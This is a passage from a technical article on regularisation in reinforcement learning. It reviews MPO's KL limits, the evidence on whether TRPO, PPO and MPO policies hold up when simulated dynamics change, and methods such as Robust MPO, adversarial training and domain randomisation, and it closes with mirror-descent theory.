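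If outcomes are uncertain, the same calculation produces a risk-seeking policy. Suppose a safe action always gives −1, while a gamble gives 0 or −10 with equal probability, an average of −5. The chance of "success" is about 0.50 with the gamble and e⁻¹, or 0.37, with the safe action. With no initial preference between the two, the inferred policy therefore gambles 58 per cent of the time, although the gamble is much worse on average. Levine warns about this behaviour, which arises because conditioning on success also means assuming good luck. A robust MDP instead assumes the worst.

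Levine's remedy is variational inference, which looks for the best approximate answer within a restricted family. Here the restriction fixes the transition probabilities and lets only the policy change. In the example, the program then gambles about 2 per cent of the time. MPO uses the same restriction. The restriction removes the false optimism but adds no protection against wrong dynamics, because the calculation assumes the nominal environment is correct. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticises Levine's framing and presents a modified version, K-learning, as a more principled treatment of statistical inference.

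Abdolmaleki and colleagues turn this idea into an objective with two policies. The network's policy is π, with weights θ, and q is a temporary policy that the algorithm uses to improve it. The objective is the expected value, under q, of

Σ γᵗ [ r_t − α KL(q ‖ π) ] + log p(θ),

where the KL divergence compares the two policies in the state at step t, and p(θ) expresses a prior preference for some network weights over others. MPO alternates between improving q with π fixed and fitting π to q. Statisticians call this scheme expectation–maximisation. Fitting a model while taking account of a prior is maximum a posteriori estimation, which gives MPO its name.

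MPO's KL term is a drift regulariser, not a penalty towards a fixed reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains the difference. If π never changes and gives every action the same probability, improving q alone is MaxEnt RL. MPO also updates π, so the reference moves with each round. MPO's action values include only the task's rewards, with no KL or entropy terms.

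### MPO's first step: reweighting the actions

In the first step, MPO looks for the q with the highest expected action value. Choosing the penalty weight α would be difficult, because rewards and KL divergences are on unrelated scales. Abdolmaleki and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with a limit δ on the average KL divergence from q to π. The solution is

q(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) e^(Q(s,a)/η).

This resembles the update in relative entropy policy search, but MPO limits only the change in action probabilities and leaves the distribution of states alone. The number η, the temperature, sets how strongly q favours high values. MPO finds it by minimising a dual function, which turns the limited search over policies into a search over one number:

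g(η) = ηδ + η × average over states of ln Σ π(a|s) e^(Q(s,a)/η).

The function is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys in which the search could get stuck.

Suppose a policy picks each of two actions half the time in a single state, and the action values are 1 and 0. With η = 1, the weights are e¹ and e⁰, or 2.718 and 1, so q = (0.731, 0.269). Its KL divergence from the old policy is 0.731 ln(0.731/0.5) + 0.269 ln(0.269/0.5), or about 0.111, slightly above the limit of 0.1 used in the MPO experiments. The dual function has its minimum at η ≈ 1.06, which gives q = (0.72, 0.28) and a divergence of 0.1. The dual's minimum value is 0.72, which is the highest expected action value possible within the limit.

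If the action values were 10 and 0 instead, the minimum would move to η ≈ 10.6 and q would stay the same. With η fixed at 1, the policy would choose the better action 99.995 per cent of the time. A KL limit makes update size independent of reward scale, which helps explain why one setting can work on many tasks.

As with TRPO, limiting each update does not keep the final policy random. If the network matched q exactly each time, the probability of the better action would exceed 0.999 after three rounds.

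### MPO's second step: fitting the network

In practice, MPO calculates q only for a sample of states and actions. It draws states from a replay buffer, which stores past experience, including data from older policies. For each state, it samples several actions from the current policy, and a second network estimates their values. MPO then trains the policy network on the weighted actions by ordinary supervised learning, adjusting θ to make the highly weighted ones more probable. The network has to generalise from this sample to other states and actions.

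Errors in the estimated values or a small sample of actions can skew the network's update. The second step therefore has its own KL limit, which comes from choosing a prior p(θ) centred on the current weights. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that this limit greatly increased stability.

The two limits measure KL divergence in opposite directions. The first uses KL(q ‖ π), which stays finite when q drops an action that π takes. If π picks two actions equally often and q drops one, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69. The second uses KL(π_old ‖ π_new), the same direction as TRPO and PPO. This divergence grows without bound as the new policy's probability for any action that the old policy takes approaches zero. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that this direction makes the policy's entropy less likely to collapse.

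Robot policies usually choose actions from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with a mean and a covariance (its spread in several dimensions). The original MPO experiments used separate KL limits, 0.1 for the mean and 0.0001 for the covariance, so that the mean could change quickly while exploration shrank slowly. In *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) also fitted the mean and covariance separately.

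A one-dimensional example shows why this helps. Suppose the old policy has mean 0 and variance 1, and the best sampled actions lie around 2, with a variance of 0.25. Fitting the mean and variance together, without limits, gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25. The policy then explores less, even though better actions may lie further out. The follow-up method instead fits the variance as though the mean were still 0, which gives 2² + 0.25 = 4.25. The policy therefore explores more widely while the mean is moving, and the variance shrinks once the mean stops changing. This preserves exploration without an entropy bonus.

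The follow-up also tightened the limits to 0.0005 for the mean and 0.00001 for the covariance. In one dimension, these let the mean move by about 3 per cent of a standard deviation and the standard deviation change by about 0.3 per cent before the algorithm updates its reference policy. The limits are hard constraints in the mathematical formulation, but the program enforces them only approximately, by adjusting a penalty weight for each limit with gradient steps while it trains the network.

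Abdolmaleki and colleagues loosened the limit on the mean to 5, in effect removing it, on two artificial problems where the action values were known exactly, because the algorithm could safely exploit those values as much as possible. They kept the limit tight in the robot tasks, where the values are noisy estimates. The limit therefore protects against errors in the estimated values of the training task and does not depend on how the environment might change later.

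Abdolmaleki and colleagues proved that, in a version of MPO with a fixed penalty instead of hard limits, sufficiently small steps never lower the regularised objective. The proof assumes exact values and a single environment, so it too does not cover other dynamics.

### What the MPO experiments measured

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MPO on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot problems, using the same KL limits on every task. MPO learned stably on all of them and needed fewer than 1,000 trajectories on average to reach its best performance. On some tasks PPO took more than ten times as long. On an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, MPO matched PPO's final performance after about 70,000 trajectories, while PPO needed about a million.

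MPO's speed is weak evidence that its regularisation helps. MPO learns from a replay buffer and an action-value network, while PPO discards each batch after its updates, and reusing data could account for much of the gap. A more useful comparison kept the replay buffer and the value network but replaced the KL limits with an entropy bonus. That version performed well when the bonus's weight suited the task, but with one weight for all tasks, learning was unstable on some. The KL limits were thus easier to set than the entropy bonus.

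The same limits also worked on five Atari games, with mixed results. MPO equalled the best earlier method on Pong, with 20.9 points, but scored 360.5 on Breakout, where the best earlier method scored 748. Abdolmaleki and colleagues called this test a proof of concept for the robustness of the algorithm and its hyperparameters.

In the follow-up, Abdolmaleki and colleagues used the same settings for 31 tasks, with five runs of each. In one task, a humanoid has to stand up, and returns reach about 4 million, far higher than in the other tasks. Without KL limits in the second step, training a humanoid to stand became unstable and ended with much lower performance. On an obstacle course, a loose limit on the mean reduced performance, and a very tight one slowed learning.

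These results support robustness in the sense that one choice of hyperparameters works on many tasks, but they do not show that the choice hardly matters. The follow-up calls the KL limits the most important hyperparameters, and its tests show that bad values do harm.

Neither paper tested a trained policy under changed dynamics or rewards. To make MPO robust to such changes, later researchers added a worst-case calculation and called the result Robust MPO.

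### The three algorithms compared

Most of the restraints in the table compare the new policy with a recent one, so they are drift regularisers. Only PPO's optional entropy bonus has a fixed reference. None of the stated reasons for using these restraints is to perform well in a changed environment.

| Algorithm | Regulariser | Measured against | Hard or soft | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
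| TRPO | Average KL divergence of at most 0.01 | Previous policy | Hard, with a check on sampled data | Steady improvement and reliable step sizes |
| PPO, clipped | Probability ratios clipped at 0.8 and 1.2 | Policy that collected the batch | Soft: removes an incentive | TRPO's reliability with simpler updates and repeated use of data |
| PPO, adaptive penalty | β × average KL divergence | Policy that collected the batch | Soft, with β adjusted after each update | Same as for clipping |
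| PPO, optional bonus | Entropy, with weight 0.01 on Atari | Equal probability for all actions | Soft | Exploration |
| MPO, first step | Average KL divergence of at most 0.1 | Previous policy | Hard, through the temperature η | A setting that does not depend on the scale of rewards |
| MPO, second step | KL limits, separate for mean and covariance | Previous policy | Hard in form, approximate in practice | Less overfitting to samples and no early loss of exploration |

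## Tests in changed environments, from 2017

The papers that introduced TRPO, PPO and MPO tested each policy in the environment where it had trained. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO policies in simulators with standard masses and friction, then tested them with each changed. When the friction differed from its training value, the policies' returns fell significantly. TRPO's limit on policy change is therefore not enough to make a policy robust to changed dynamics. The experiment doesn't show whether the limit helps at all, because every policy trained with TRPO. Showing that would require a comparison with algorithms that lack such a limit.

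### Algorithms with and without limits on policy change

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO with A2C (advantage actor-critic), which has an entropy bonus but neither clipping nor a KL limit. They used six simulated tasks, including the cart-pole, a pendulum and a hopping robot, and made three versions of each. In the default version, quantities such as length, mass and friction keep their usual values. In the varied version, they change at random from episode to episode within a range around those values, and in the extreme version they fall outside that range. For example, the pendulum's length is 1 in the default version, between 0.75 and 1.25 in the varied version, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the extreme version.

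Packer and colleagues trained each policy for 15,000 episodes and then tested it on 1,000. They scored it by the percentage of test episodes in which it reached a goal, such as walking 20 metres. They preferred this to the return because a robot with a heavier torso uses more energy, which lowers its reward even if it walks just as far. The table gives averages over the six tasks, with standard deviations over five runs.

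| Training and test versions | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Default in both | 78.1 ± 6.1 | 78.2 ± 1.5 |
| Varied in both | 76.6 ± 1.5 | 70.6 ± 6.7 |
| Test outside the training range | 63.7 ± 2.1 | 48.4 ± 3.2 |

The last row combines three cases: training on the default version and testing on the varied one, training on default and testing on extreme, and training on varied and testing on extreme. The two algorithms did equally well in the default environment, so A2C's 15-point lead in the last row does not come from better policies for that environment.

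If clipping by itself made policies much more robust, PPO should have done better than A2C here. The result does not prove that clipping is useless or harmful, because the two algorithms also use different optimisers, and Packer and colleagues tuned the weight of the entropy bonus for A2C but not for PPO. A2C's lead may be partly due to its entropy bonus.

The averages also combine very different results across tasks. On the hopping robot, PPO succeeded in 85.5 per cent of episodes when it trained and tested on the default version, but scored only 10.4 per cent on the combined measure outside the training range. On the cart-pole, A2C scored 93.6 per cent on that measure.

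Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO and TRPO with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which learns from a replay buffer, trains a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and has neither clipping nor a KL limit. For each algorithm and each of five tasks, they trained 12 policies with different random seeds for four million steps each, and tested every policy in 20 episodes per condition. At the start of a test episode they drew new masses, plus new friction and gravity values for the robots, and they added wind for the walker and the hopper.

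The score is the area under the curve of return against the size of the changes, so a policy scores well if its return is high and stays high as the changes grow.

| Task | PPO | TRPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,114 ± 567 | 2,648 ± 418 | 1,929 ± 840 |
| Hopper | 1,640 ± 507 | 1,623 ± 374 | 1,074 ± 358 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,871 ± 584 | 2,265 ± 1,191 | 1,964 ± 452 |
| Pendulum on a cart | 942 ± 178 | 676 ± 371 | 609 ± 281 |
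| Double pendulum | 7,014 ± 851 | 6,104 ± 1,530 | 2,216 ± 916 |

TRPO has a higher average score than DDPG on all five tasks, and PPO does on four. These averages alone don't show that limiting policy change makes policies more robust, because they reflect both how well an algorithm learned the task and how much its policy loses when the masses change. DDPG's very low score on the double pendulum, for example, could come from failed training, fragility or both. Neither PPO nor TRPO was consistently more robust than the other.

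Zhao and colleagues report that PPO's average return on the walker was 3,725 in the unchanged environment. Moderate changes reduced it by 13 per cent, to 3,229, and changes twice as large reduced it by 34 per cent, to 2,462.

### Entropy bonuses and smaller networks

Zhao and colleagues also modified PPO in several ways and repeated the tests. One version had an entropy bonus, another had a smaller network, with 16 units in each hidden layer instead of 64, and a third trained in environments whose masses and other properties varied from episode to episode. The scores below are for the same changed environments as before.

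| Task | PPO | With entropy bonus | With smaller network | With varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,114 ± 567 | 3,272 ± 740 | 2,316 ± 618 | 2,233 ± 602 |
| Hopper | 1,640 ± 507 | 1,780 ± 259 | 1,970 ± 543 | 1,940 ± 425 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,871 ± 584 | 2,678 ± 1,455 | 3,035 ± 1,310 | 3,748 ± 1,551 |
| Pendulum on a cart | 942 ± 178 | 1,000 ± 0.3 | 999 ± 4 | 999 ± 2 |
| Double pendulum | 7,014 ± 851 | 7,437 ± 697 | 8,032 ± 189 | 8,174 ± 178 |

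This comparison isolates the effect of the entropy bonus, because the rest of the algorithm stays the same. The bonus raised the average score on every task, but if the ± figures are standard deviations over the 12 seeds, only the gain on the walker is clearly too large to be chance. When the masses of the double pendulum changed at every timestep instead of once per episode, PPO scored lower with the bonus (5,623) than without it (7,495).

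The smaller network also raised the average on every task, with clear gains on the half-cheetah and the double pendulum, even though it does not reward randomness or restrict the size of an update. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the smaller network and the entropy bonus both reduce overfitting, making the policy depend less on details of its training environment. If so, the entropy bonus is one of several ways to get the same benefit, which need not come from any special link between entropy and worst-case dynamics.

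### A penalty for abrupt behaviour

TRPO's limit compares the new policy with the old one in the same state. Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, added a penalty that compares one policy's behaviour in neighbouring states. For each state s that the policy visits, the program searches within a small distance of s for the state s̃ where the policy acts most differently. The penalty is

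λ × average over s of [ max over s̃ near s of D(π(·|s), π(·|s̃)) ],

where D is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions and λ is a weight. The search takes ten gradient steps, and TRPO's own KL limit stays in place.

Suppose a cart-pole policy draws its push from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 newtons. The average push is 1 newton when the pole leans by 2 degrees and 1.5 newtons when it leans by 2.1. For two bell curves of equal width, D is the squared difference between the averages divided by twice the variance, here 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The program can reduce D by making the two average pushes more alike or by making the policy more random. Raising the standard deviation to 1 newton cuts D to 0.125, so a smoothness penalty of this form can also encourage randomness.

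Shen and colleagues trained ten policies per task with the penalty and ten without it. They then disturbed the state each policy observes, either at random or in the direction that changes its actions most. On a simulated swimming robot, the penalised policies' return fell much more slowly as the disturbance grew. This is good evidence that the penalty works, although they tuned the penalty's two settings and left TRPO's at their standard values.

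The test closely matches the penalty because both concern small errors in the observed state. The test did not change the robot's body or the fluid around it. In a pole-balancing task, a longer pole changes the effect of each push, and a policy that acts smoothly may still push too hard or too late. The result therefore supports robustness to observation noise but gives no direct evidence about robustness to changed dynamics.

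### Training against an adversary

Pinto and colleagues made TRPO policies more robust by changing the training environment. They reasoned that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts as a force on the robot's feet against the direction of motion. A policy that has learned to withstand many forces may therefore also withstand differences in friction or mass.

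Their method trains two policies. The protagonist learns to do the task, while the adversary applies forces at chosen points, such as the centre of the pole or the walker's feet, and receives the negative of the protagonist's reward. TRPO trains them in alternating phases, starting with the protagonist, and keeps one fixed while it updates the other. The experimenter sets the adversary's strength. At zero strength the method is ordinary TRPO, while a very strong adversary makes learning unstable or the task impossible.

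The adversary learned sensible attacks. When the cart was still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to stay under it.

For each of five tasks, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with the adversary and 50 with TRPO alone. They then changed the mass of the pendulum or of the robot's torso, and they also changed the friction for robots that touch the ground. They left out the swimmer because such changes hardly affect it. The policies trained with an adversary kept significantly higher returns. On the hopper and the half-cheetah, they also did better under most combinations of changed mass and changed friction.

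Both groups trained with TRPO, so the KL limit cannot explain the difference between them. Part of the difference may come from better training in general, since the adversary also raised the average return over the 50 policies on four of the five tasks in the unchanged environment. The best hopper policies had almost equal returns there, 3,590 with the adversary and 3,614 without. Shen and colleagues also criticise the method as requiring a lot of computation for a marginal gain in performance.

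EPOpt, an earlier method, trains a policy on difficult conditions without needing a second policy. It runs many episodes with different physical properties, such as mass and length, and learns only from those with the lowest returns. Packer and colleagues combined it with PPO and kept the worst tenth of the episodes. Success outside the training range rose from 48.4 to 59.3 per cent. The gains came from the pendulum, the half-cheetah and the hopper, where actions are continuous forces. On the other three tasks, where the program picks from two or three actions, EPOpt made PPO generalise worse. Combined with A2C, it mostly failed to learn even the default version of the tasks. PPO's clipping was present with and without EPOpt, so here too the improvement came from something other than the regulariser.

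### Robust MPO

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, built the worst case into MPO itself. MPO learns action values by moving its estimate for each action towards a target, which is the reward plus γ times the estimated value of what comes next. Robust MPO replaces the target with

r + γ × min over p in U of Q(s′, a′), with s′ drawn from p and a′ from the current policy,

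where U contains three simulators that differ in one property, such as the length of the pole. The program acts only in the nominal simulator. For each stored state and action, it also works out where the same action would have led in the other simulators, and it uses the lowest of the three values. A gentler version, called soft-robust, uses their average.

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a next state worth 90 with the nominal pole, 80 with a longer pole and 40 with the longest pole. With γ = 0.99, the action's target is 1 + 0.99 × 90, or 90.1, under ordinary MPO and 1 + 0.99 × 40, or 40.6, under Robust MPO. A more cautious action, with the same reward and next states worth 75, 72 and 70, has a target of 75.3 under ordinary MPO and 70.3 under Robust MPO. The first action therefore has the higher target under ordinary MPO, and the cautious action has the higher target under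 Robust MPO. The soft-robust target is also slightly higher for the cautious action, at 72.6 compared with 70.3 for the first.

The rest of MPO, including its KL limits, stays the same. The method takes the minimum separately for each state and action, so it assumes rectangularity, which makes it pessimistic.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested the method on nine control tasks, with 30,000 training episodes per run and five runs of each version. They tested every policy on three values not used in training. The table shows some of the values.

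| Task | Property | Training set (nominal value first) | Test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | Pole length (m) | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Pendulum, swinging up | Ball mass (kg) | 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
| Walker, walking | Thigh length (m) | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 |
| Half-cheetah, running | Torso length (m) | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 |
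| Robot hand | Half the cube's width (m) | 0.025, 0.022, 0.02 | 0.021, 0.018, 0.015 |

Robust MPO had a higher average return than ordinary MPO on the test values of all nine tasks. The soft-robust version beat ordinary MPO on every task except the half-cheetah, but it did not beat the robust version. On the walking task, the robust policy learned to drag one leg, while the ordinary policy learned a regular gait.

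In a harder test, a simulated hand had to turn a cube to a given orientation. Each state consisted of 79 numbers and each action of 20. After 6,000 training episodes, again with five runs, the robust version did better, especially with the smallest cubes.

These results are strong evidence that MPO's KL limits are not enough for robustness, since ordinary MPO had the same limits and did worse every time. The test values lie outside the uncertainty set, so the gains on them are an experimental finding about generalisation and do not confirm a max-min guarantee, which covers only the dynamics in the set.

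Mankowitz and colleagues tested several other explanations on the cart-pole and the pendulum. One was that the robust program does better only because it gets more data, since it receives three next states for every action. To test this, they trained ordinary MPO for three times as many episodes. Its performance in the changed environments did not improve and sometimes fell, which they attribute to overfitting to the nominal environment.

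The robust policies' performance depended on the training values. On the cart-pole, they were nearly optimal when the longest training pole was close in length to the test poles, and did less well when it was 3.5 metres long. Their advantage also depended on the nominal environment. In the main tests, Mankowitz and colleagues usually made the smallest training value nominal, far from the test values, to bring out the strengths of the robust policies. When they made the middle or largest pole length nominal instead, ordinary MPO did about as well as Robust MPO on the cart-pole. On the pendulum, a middle nominal value was still far from the test values, and Robust MPO stayed well ahead.

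Mankowitz and colleagues also replaced the alternative simulators with models learned from recorded data. With very little data, the models were too inaccurate to be useful. With more data, the resulting policies did better under large changes than those trained with the true simulators, but this advantage disappeared with still more data. They hypothesise that the advantage arose because slightly wrong models expose the program to a wider range of next states.

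Mankowitz and colleagues also put the worst-case target into a different algorithm, stochastic value gradients, and it again produced much better results in the changed environments. The benefit therefore does not depend on MPO's KL limits.

They also tried an extra penalty in the action values, equal to a weight times the KL divergence from the previous policy. They call this entropy regularisation, but it is a drift regulariser. The main results above include this penalty in both the ordinary and the robust versions. The robust version beat the ordinary one with or without the penalty. Adding the penalty usually made little difference, though it improved results considerably on the half-cheetah.

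### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation is another way to prepare a policy for changed dynamics. It maximises the average return over many varied simulators, and it needs no adversary or change to PPO.

In the tests by Packer and colleagues, PPO policies trained on the default version usually did much worse on the varied one. PPO trained on the varied version succeeded there in 70.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 78.2 per cent when it trained and tested on the default. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, varied training doubled PPO's score on the half-cheetah but hardly changed it on the walker. Under moderate changes, the walker's average return was lower with varied training (2,985) than without it (3,229), but the difference was within the spread between seeds.

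Mankowitz and colleagues compared domain randomisation with Robust MPO, which uses their worst-case target. With the same three training values, Robust MPO did significantly better on both the cart-pole and the pendulum. On the pendulum, domain randomisation improved when they gave it 100 variations instead of three, but it still did not overtake Robust MPO. The soft-robust version also did better than domain randomisation with three values, although both methods average. The soft-robust version averages the values of three possible outcomes of the same action, whereas domain randomisation averages the errors from separate episodes, each in a single environment.

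When a policy trained with PPO in simulation works on a real robot, domain randomisation could explain the success. If the training covered many combinations of mass and friction, the real robot may behave much like one of the simulated ones, and the policy could succeed without any help from clipping. Mankowitz and colleagues cite a robot hand by Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) as an example of the technique. PPO's stability could still contribute indirectly by making it practical to train on so many variations at once, but a different algorithm that trained equally well on the same variations should produce an equally robust policy.

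Separating these explanations requires comparing policies with and without clipping, each with and without domain randomisation. A successful transfer to a robot covers only one of these four combinations.

### Newer benchmarks and the untested settings

These studies are hard to compare because each uses its own tasks, changes and scores. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Gymnasium* that researchers often evaluate robust algorithms in one-off environments that may suit the algorithm they propose. Their benchmark has more than 60 tasks, mostly with simulated robots, and can disturb the observed state, the observed reward, the action or the environment. The disturbance may be random noise, an adversary's choice, a lasting change to the robot (such as a torso that grows from 0.3 to 0.5) or an outside influence such as wind. It can occur at every step, once per episode or at other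 intervals.

Gu and colleagues tested standard algorithms and ones designed for robustness or safety. The algorithms often fell short on difficult tasks, even with only one type of disturbance. This suggests that the fragility in the older studies extends beyond their particular tasks. The benchmark does not identify the cause, because it tests complete algorithms and so cannot isolate the effect of one regulariser.

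The most direct experiment on clipping and KL limits would train policies with several clip ranges or KL limits in one environment and test them in others. None of the five studies from 2017 to 2020 set out to do this. Zhao and colleagues used a clip range of 0.2 for every PPO policy and a KL limit of 0.01 for every TRPO policy. Mankowitz and colleagues list a single set of KL limits for MPO.

Packer and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of regularisation. They used a version of PPO with a memory, which can adapt to its environment over several episodes, and tuned the weight of a KL penalty towards the previous policy. The method's partial success seemed to depend on a weight above zero. But they chose the weight by success in the training version of each task, and the method generalised less well than ordinary PPO. The penalty seems to have helped the method to learn at all.

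Such an experiment would also have to control for the amount of learning. When Zhao and colleagues trained PPO on the walker, training return and the score in disturbed environments at first rose together, but the policy later overfitted to its training environment. A tight clip range slows learning, so after a fixed number of steps the policy might be more robust only because it has not yet overfitted. Stopping a run with a wider clip range sooner could have the same effect. To isolate the effect of the clip range, the experiment would have to compare policies that earn similar returns in the nominal environment.

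## What the limits on change do during training: studies from 2018

None of the tests in changed environments isolated the effect of clipping or a KL limit. Other researchers examined whether these limits keep successive policies close and learning steady in the training environment, as they were designed to.

### Ratios and KL divergence in practice

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with TRPO and two versions of PPO. One was the standard software, and the other, PPO-M, kept the clipped objective but left out several extras. During training, the researchers recorded the largest probability ratio in the batch and the average KL divergence between successive policies.

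In both versions of PPO, the largest ratio was consistently above the clipping range. TRPO's ratios also left the range, although TRPO is not designed to control them. The average KL divergence stayed small. With well-tuned settings, both versions of PPO kept it at or below about 0.07, TRPO's limit on this task.

The ratio test is very strict, because one sample in a batch of 2,048 is enough to fail it. The KL test is lenient, because its limit of 0.07 is seven times the original TRPO setting and more than three times the divergence that PPO could produce if every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2.

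Karpel, Sabach and colleagues (2025), in *Directional-Clamp PPO*, measured how far PPO's ratios typically are from 1. If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the root-mean-square distance could not exceed 0.2. Calculated from their figures, the distance was about 0.1 on the walker and on Ant. On the hopper it was 0.27 for actions with negative advantages and 0.39 for those with positive ones. On the humanoid it was 0.27 and 1.17 respectively, though the 1.17 probably reflects a few enormous ratios. So PPO keeps most ratios fairly close to 1 on some tasks but not on others.

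Engstrom and colleagues attribute the large ratios to how PPO optimises its objective. Clipping does not affect the first gradient step, so the size of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the surrogate. Their measurements fit this explanation. PPO and PPO-M have the same clipped objective, but the KL divergence between successive policies kept rising in PPO-M, while in standard PPO it peaked halfway through training and then fell.

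### The source of PPO's lead over TRPO

Engstrom and colleagues found nine extras in the standard PPO software that the PPO paper barely mentions or leaves out. These include rescaling rewards, normalising observations, choosing the network's starting weights in a particular way, lowering the learning rate during training and limiting the size of each gradient. None of the extras depends on clipping, so they could also add them to TRPO, which they called TRPO+. They also trained PPO with the extras but without clipping. The table shows average returns, each from at least 80 trained policies.

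| Algorithm | Extras | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO-M | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO+ | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without clipping | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO beat plain TRPO by 501 points on the walker, 470 on the hopper and 220 on the humanoid. PPO-M, which lacks the extras, lost to TRPO by 56 points on the walker and beat it by 99 on the hopper and 88 on the humanoid. Most of PPO's lead therefore came from the extras. They also helped TRPO, and on the humanoid TRPO+ did much better than PPO. However, TRPO+ had an advantage because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of extras, whereas PPO used the standard set.

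Removing clipping made little difference on the hopper and the humanoid, but it lowered the average score on the walker by 425 points, more than the uncertainty in the averages. Clipping therefore helps on some tasks but is not essential for good performance.

This seems to conflict with the original PPO experiments, in which training without any limit on policy change failed badly on the half-cheetah. The learning rate may partly explain the difference. The best learning rates that Engstrom and colleagues found for PPO without clipping were 5 to 7.5 times lower than those for standard PPO. Smaller gradient steps also keep successive policies close, so the lower rates still limited how much the policy changed. Engstrom and colleagues also did not test the half-cheetah.

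### Noisy gradients and inaccurate values

TRPO's guarantees assume exact advantages. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how far PPO and TRPO are from this ideal. They estimated the true gradient for a humanoid policy from ten million samples and compared it with gradients from about 2,000 samples, the usual batch size. The two often pointed in very different directions, and their correlation was sometimes zero or negative. The small-batch estimates got worse as training progressed.

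The value network was inaccurate too. PPO and TRPO train it to predict targets that depend partly on its own earlier estimates. It predicted those targets well, but on the walker its values differed from the true ones by about 50 per cent. Even so, policies trained without it earned almost ten times less reward.

Ilyas and colleagues also checked whether steps that increase the surrogate increase the true return. They did early in training, but later, with the usual amount of data, they often reduced it. With far more data, the surrogate matched the true return much better for TRPO, but PPO's steps often still reduced the return. The policies still improved during training, so PPO and TRPO learn well in practice without the improvement at every update that the theory describes.

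### Regularised MDPs and policy mirror descent

Theorists meanwhile developed a general account of regularised policy updates. Kleuker and colleagues name *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* by Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) as a milestone in this work. A regularised MDP is one with an MDP regulariser, whose function h must be convex. To solve it, the theory borrows an optimisation method called mirror descent. To minimise a function f, mirror descent moves from the current point x_k to the x that minimises

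⟨x, ∇f(x_k)⟩ + λ B(x, x_k).

The first term is the slope of f at x_k applied to x, and B is a Bregman divergence, which measures distance with the help of a convex function ω:

B(x, y) = ω(x) − ω(y) − ⟨∇ω(y), x − y⟩.

B is the gap at x between ω and its tangent at y. If ω(x) = x², for example, the gap at x = 3 with y = 1 is 9 − 1 − 2 × 2 = 4, the squared distance between x and y. With this ω, mirror descent becomes ordinary gradient descent. If ω is negative entropy, B is the KL divergence.

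Policy mirror descent applies this to the action probabilities in each state. This gives the α and λ update from the start of this article, with a Bregman divergence as the drift regulariser. With exact values, the method converges to the best policy for the regularised task. It converges fastest when h also generates the divergence, as when an entropy bonus is combined with a KL penalty. The remaining error then shrinks by at least a constant factor with each update.

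### Mirror learning

Without an MDP regulariser, a much wider range of drift regularisers works. *Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, 2022) requires only that the penalty is never negative and that both the penalty and its gradient are zero when the policy does not change. An algorithm may also confine each update to a neighbourhood of the old policy, as TRPO does.

Kuba and colleagues prove that every update then improves the return or leaves it the same, and that the return converges to the best possible. The proof of improvement is short:

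1. Keeping the old policy costs no penalty and gives an average action value of V(s) in each state s.
2. The new policy maximises the average action value minus the penalty, so in every state it achieves at least V(s).
3. The penalty is never negative. Following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards is therefore at least as good as following the old policy throughout.
4. Repeating this argument at each later step shows that following the new policy all the time is at least as good too.

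A penalty that is flat at zero change keeps the policy from getting stuck. Suppose two actions have values of 1 and 0 and the old policy picks each half the time. Raising the probability of the better action by x raises the expected value by x. A penalty of 100x² is flat at zero, so a change of 0.005 gains 0.005 and incurs a penalty of only 0.0025. A penalty of 2x is not flat at zero and always exceeds the gain, so the policy would never change.

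PPO's clipped objective also fits the definition. It equals the surrogate minus the average of

max( 0, [ w − clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) ] × A ).

This penalty is zero while the ratios stay in range, so it is flat around the old policy. With a ratio of 1.5, an advantage of +1 and ε = 0.2, the penalty is 0.3.

The theorem assumes exact action values, an assumption Ilyas and colleagues found to be far from true in practice. It also assumes that each update finds the exact maximum over all possible policies, setting the probabilities in each state separately. A neural network can't do this, because a change that helps in one state may do harm in another. The bound from Achiam and colleagues covers such restricted policies, so it still allows the return to fall after an exact TRPO update.

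Kuba and colleagues argue that the theorem helps explain PPO's strong performance, but its guarantee also covers ordinary greedy policy iteration, which has no restraint, because a penalty of zero meets their conditions. Restraint matters in practice because the values are wrong, whereas the theorem assumes they are exact, in which case no restraint is necessary.

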